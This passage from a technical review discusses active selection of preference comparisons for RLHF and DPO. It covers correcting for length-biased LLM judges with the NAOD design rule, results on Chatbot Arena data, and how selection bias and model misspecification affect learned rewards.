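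Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. They chose comparisons by what they expected to learn from each, but they also updated both the reward model and the language model as labels arrived, and added a small positive nudge to each training signal. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so selection may account for only part of it.

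### Optimal design with a biased judge

A language model is a cheaper judge than a person, but it can have systematic biases that people don't share. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that selecting which answers to compare can make an otherwise harmless bias harmful.

One of their simulated cases is easy to follow if its only feature stands for length. Suppose people don't care about length and choose the first answer half the time, while the judge chooses it 60% of the time. There are three kinds of comparison:

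| First answer is | Share in the usual mix | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units longer | 10% | 1/3 |
| 2 units longer | 20% | 1/3 |
| 1 unit shorter | 70% | 1/3 |

In the usual mix, the first and second answers are equally long on average, because 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0. The judge's extra votes for first answers therefore don't favour long ones, and a reward model fitted to them correctly learns that length doesn't matter. After selection, the first answer is 1.33 units longer on average, so the reward model wrongly learns that people like long answers. Checking the judge against human labels from the usual mix wouldn't reveal this error.

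Du and colleagues correct for the habit by modelling it. A person prefers the first answer with probability σ(Δφ · θ), and the judge does so with probability

σ(Δφ · θ + W · a).

θ describes what people value, W describes features of the comparison that affect only the judge's labels, and a measures how strongly they do so. In the length example, W is always 1 and a is 0.41. The learner fits both formulas together, using a small set of human labels and a larger set of judge labels.

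Their selection rule, called NAOD, counts only the information about θ that remains after allowing for the judge's habit. If A is the information about θ, D the information about a, and C the overlap between them, what remains is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

It also favours information about the parts of the reward that most affect which answers a trained model would write.

If the first answer were always 3 units longer, we couldn't tell from the labels whether the judge prefers longer answers or tends to pick the first one. A rule that ignores this overlap selects these comparisons most often because they have the largest difference in length. It gives them 90% of the labels when every kind of comparison must get at least 5%. NAOD gives them 47.5% and gives another 47.5% to comparisons whose first answer is shorter. All the methods then fit the same correct model of the judge. According to the theory,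 which the simulations matched closely, the error with NAOD is 20% lower than with equal shares, while the rule that ignores the overlap has more than twice the error.

Du and colleagues also tested NAOD on 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, with 17 language models as judges. Budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The first measure in the table is the distance between the policy implied by the fitted reward and one fitted to a large separate set of human votes:

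| Selection | Distance from reference (× 1,000) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same as NAOD, ignoring the overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced the distance by 59% compared with random selection, but its accuracy was only 0.05 points higher, which is within the noise. Querying the most uncertain comparisons was clearly worse than random selection on both measures.

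Another 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels were used to learn the features and the judges' labelling patterns. These labels don't count towards the budgets, the largest of which includes only 512 human labels. The method is therefore mainly useful to somebody who already has many human labels. In simulations with little of this earlier data, NAOD did worse than the rule that ignores the overlap, because it described the judge poorly.

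### The classical conditions

None of the three methods records query probabilities or uses inverse-probability weights:

| Study | Query probabilities | Correction | Random data kept for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | not recorded | none | none from the comparison pool; public benchmarks instead |
| Du and colleagues | not recorded | a model of the judge's bias | yes, human votes from about 8,600 groups of related comparisons in each split |
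| Lin and colleagues | not recorded | none | 100 sampled prompts, scored by the reward model that supplied the labels |

Recording the selection probabilities would often not help. ActiveDPO, InfoMax and DeltaUCB always take the highest-scoring pair, and NAOD picks its set by optimisation, so every other pair has a probability of zero. DRTS draws a random reward between each answer's bounds, so its probabilities could be calculated. But it almost never selects an answer that is clearly neither the best nor the worst, so positivity fails for many pairs.

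ActiveUltraFeedback does at least query every prompt once. The prompts therefore keep their original shares, and only the choice of answers is unrepresentative.

It is also unclear which population of answer pairs the weighted sample should represent. The 435 pairs for a prompt come from a somewhat arbitrary choice of 30 models, and the trained model's answers will differ from those of all 30.

Using a random pair for a tenth of 60,000 prompts and DeltaUCB's choice for the rest would give every possible pair a chance of being chosen. But as with LURE, the random pairs would get nearly all the weight, so weighted training would be almost the same as training on 6,000 random comparisons. For DPO, training on 6,000 of DeltaUCB's comparisons would probably be better. The random pairs would be more useful as a test set, which could measure a reward model's accuracy to within about one percentage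 point.

### Whether the bias matters

Whether selection biases the result depends largely on whether the model can represent the judge's preferences. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers to both short and long ones 80% of the time, and a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length. If 90% of the comparisons are between short and medium answers and 10% are between medium and long ones, the longer answer wins

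0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time, so the reward model gives long answers the highest reward. If the two shares swap, the longer answer wins only 26% of the time and short answers get the highest reward. More labels don't change either result. A model with a separate reward for each length would learn from either mix that medium answers are best.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a similar example for DPO. When the language model can't represent the preferences exactly, DPO can learn the desired behaviour or its opposite depending on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited data that covers every pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the mix of compared answers affects what DPO learns, whether or not the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

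In one of the simulations by Du and colleagues, leaving the judge's habit out of the model made the error about 40 times as large. Adding one unnecessary term raised the error by only 9%. A model with enough terms to explain any pattern in the judge's labels removed the bias, but it had nearly six times the error of the correct model because it could no longer learn anything about people from those labels.

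Large language models are far more flexible than the models in these examples, and DPO did better with DRTS's very unrepresentative pairs than with random ones. That result is the best argument that the bias matters little, and the bias might even help, as in the cancelling explanation for small networks. However, DRTS changed both how much each comparison taught the model and how representative the comparisons were, so the benefit of clear contrasts could have outweighed the harm from the bias.

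The same DeltaQwen data produced the best language model under DPO and by far the worst reward model, which gained 10.0 points compared with 27.8 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. Every pair compared answers from the same two models, so the reward model may have learned to recognise the larger model's style, much as the four-group learner fitted C and ignored B.

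None of these studies isolated the effect of the bias. That would require training on the same selected comparisons with and without weights, then testing both models on random pairs and on fresh answers. The selection rule would also need a random component from the start to satisfy positivity.
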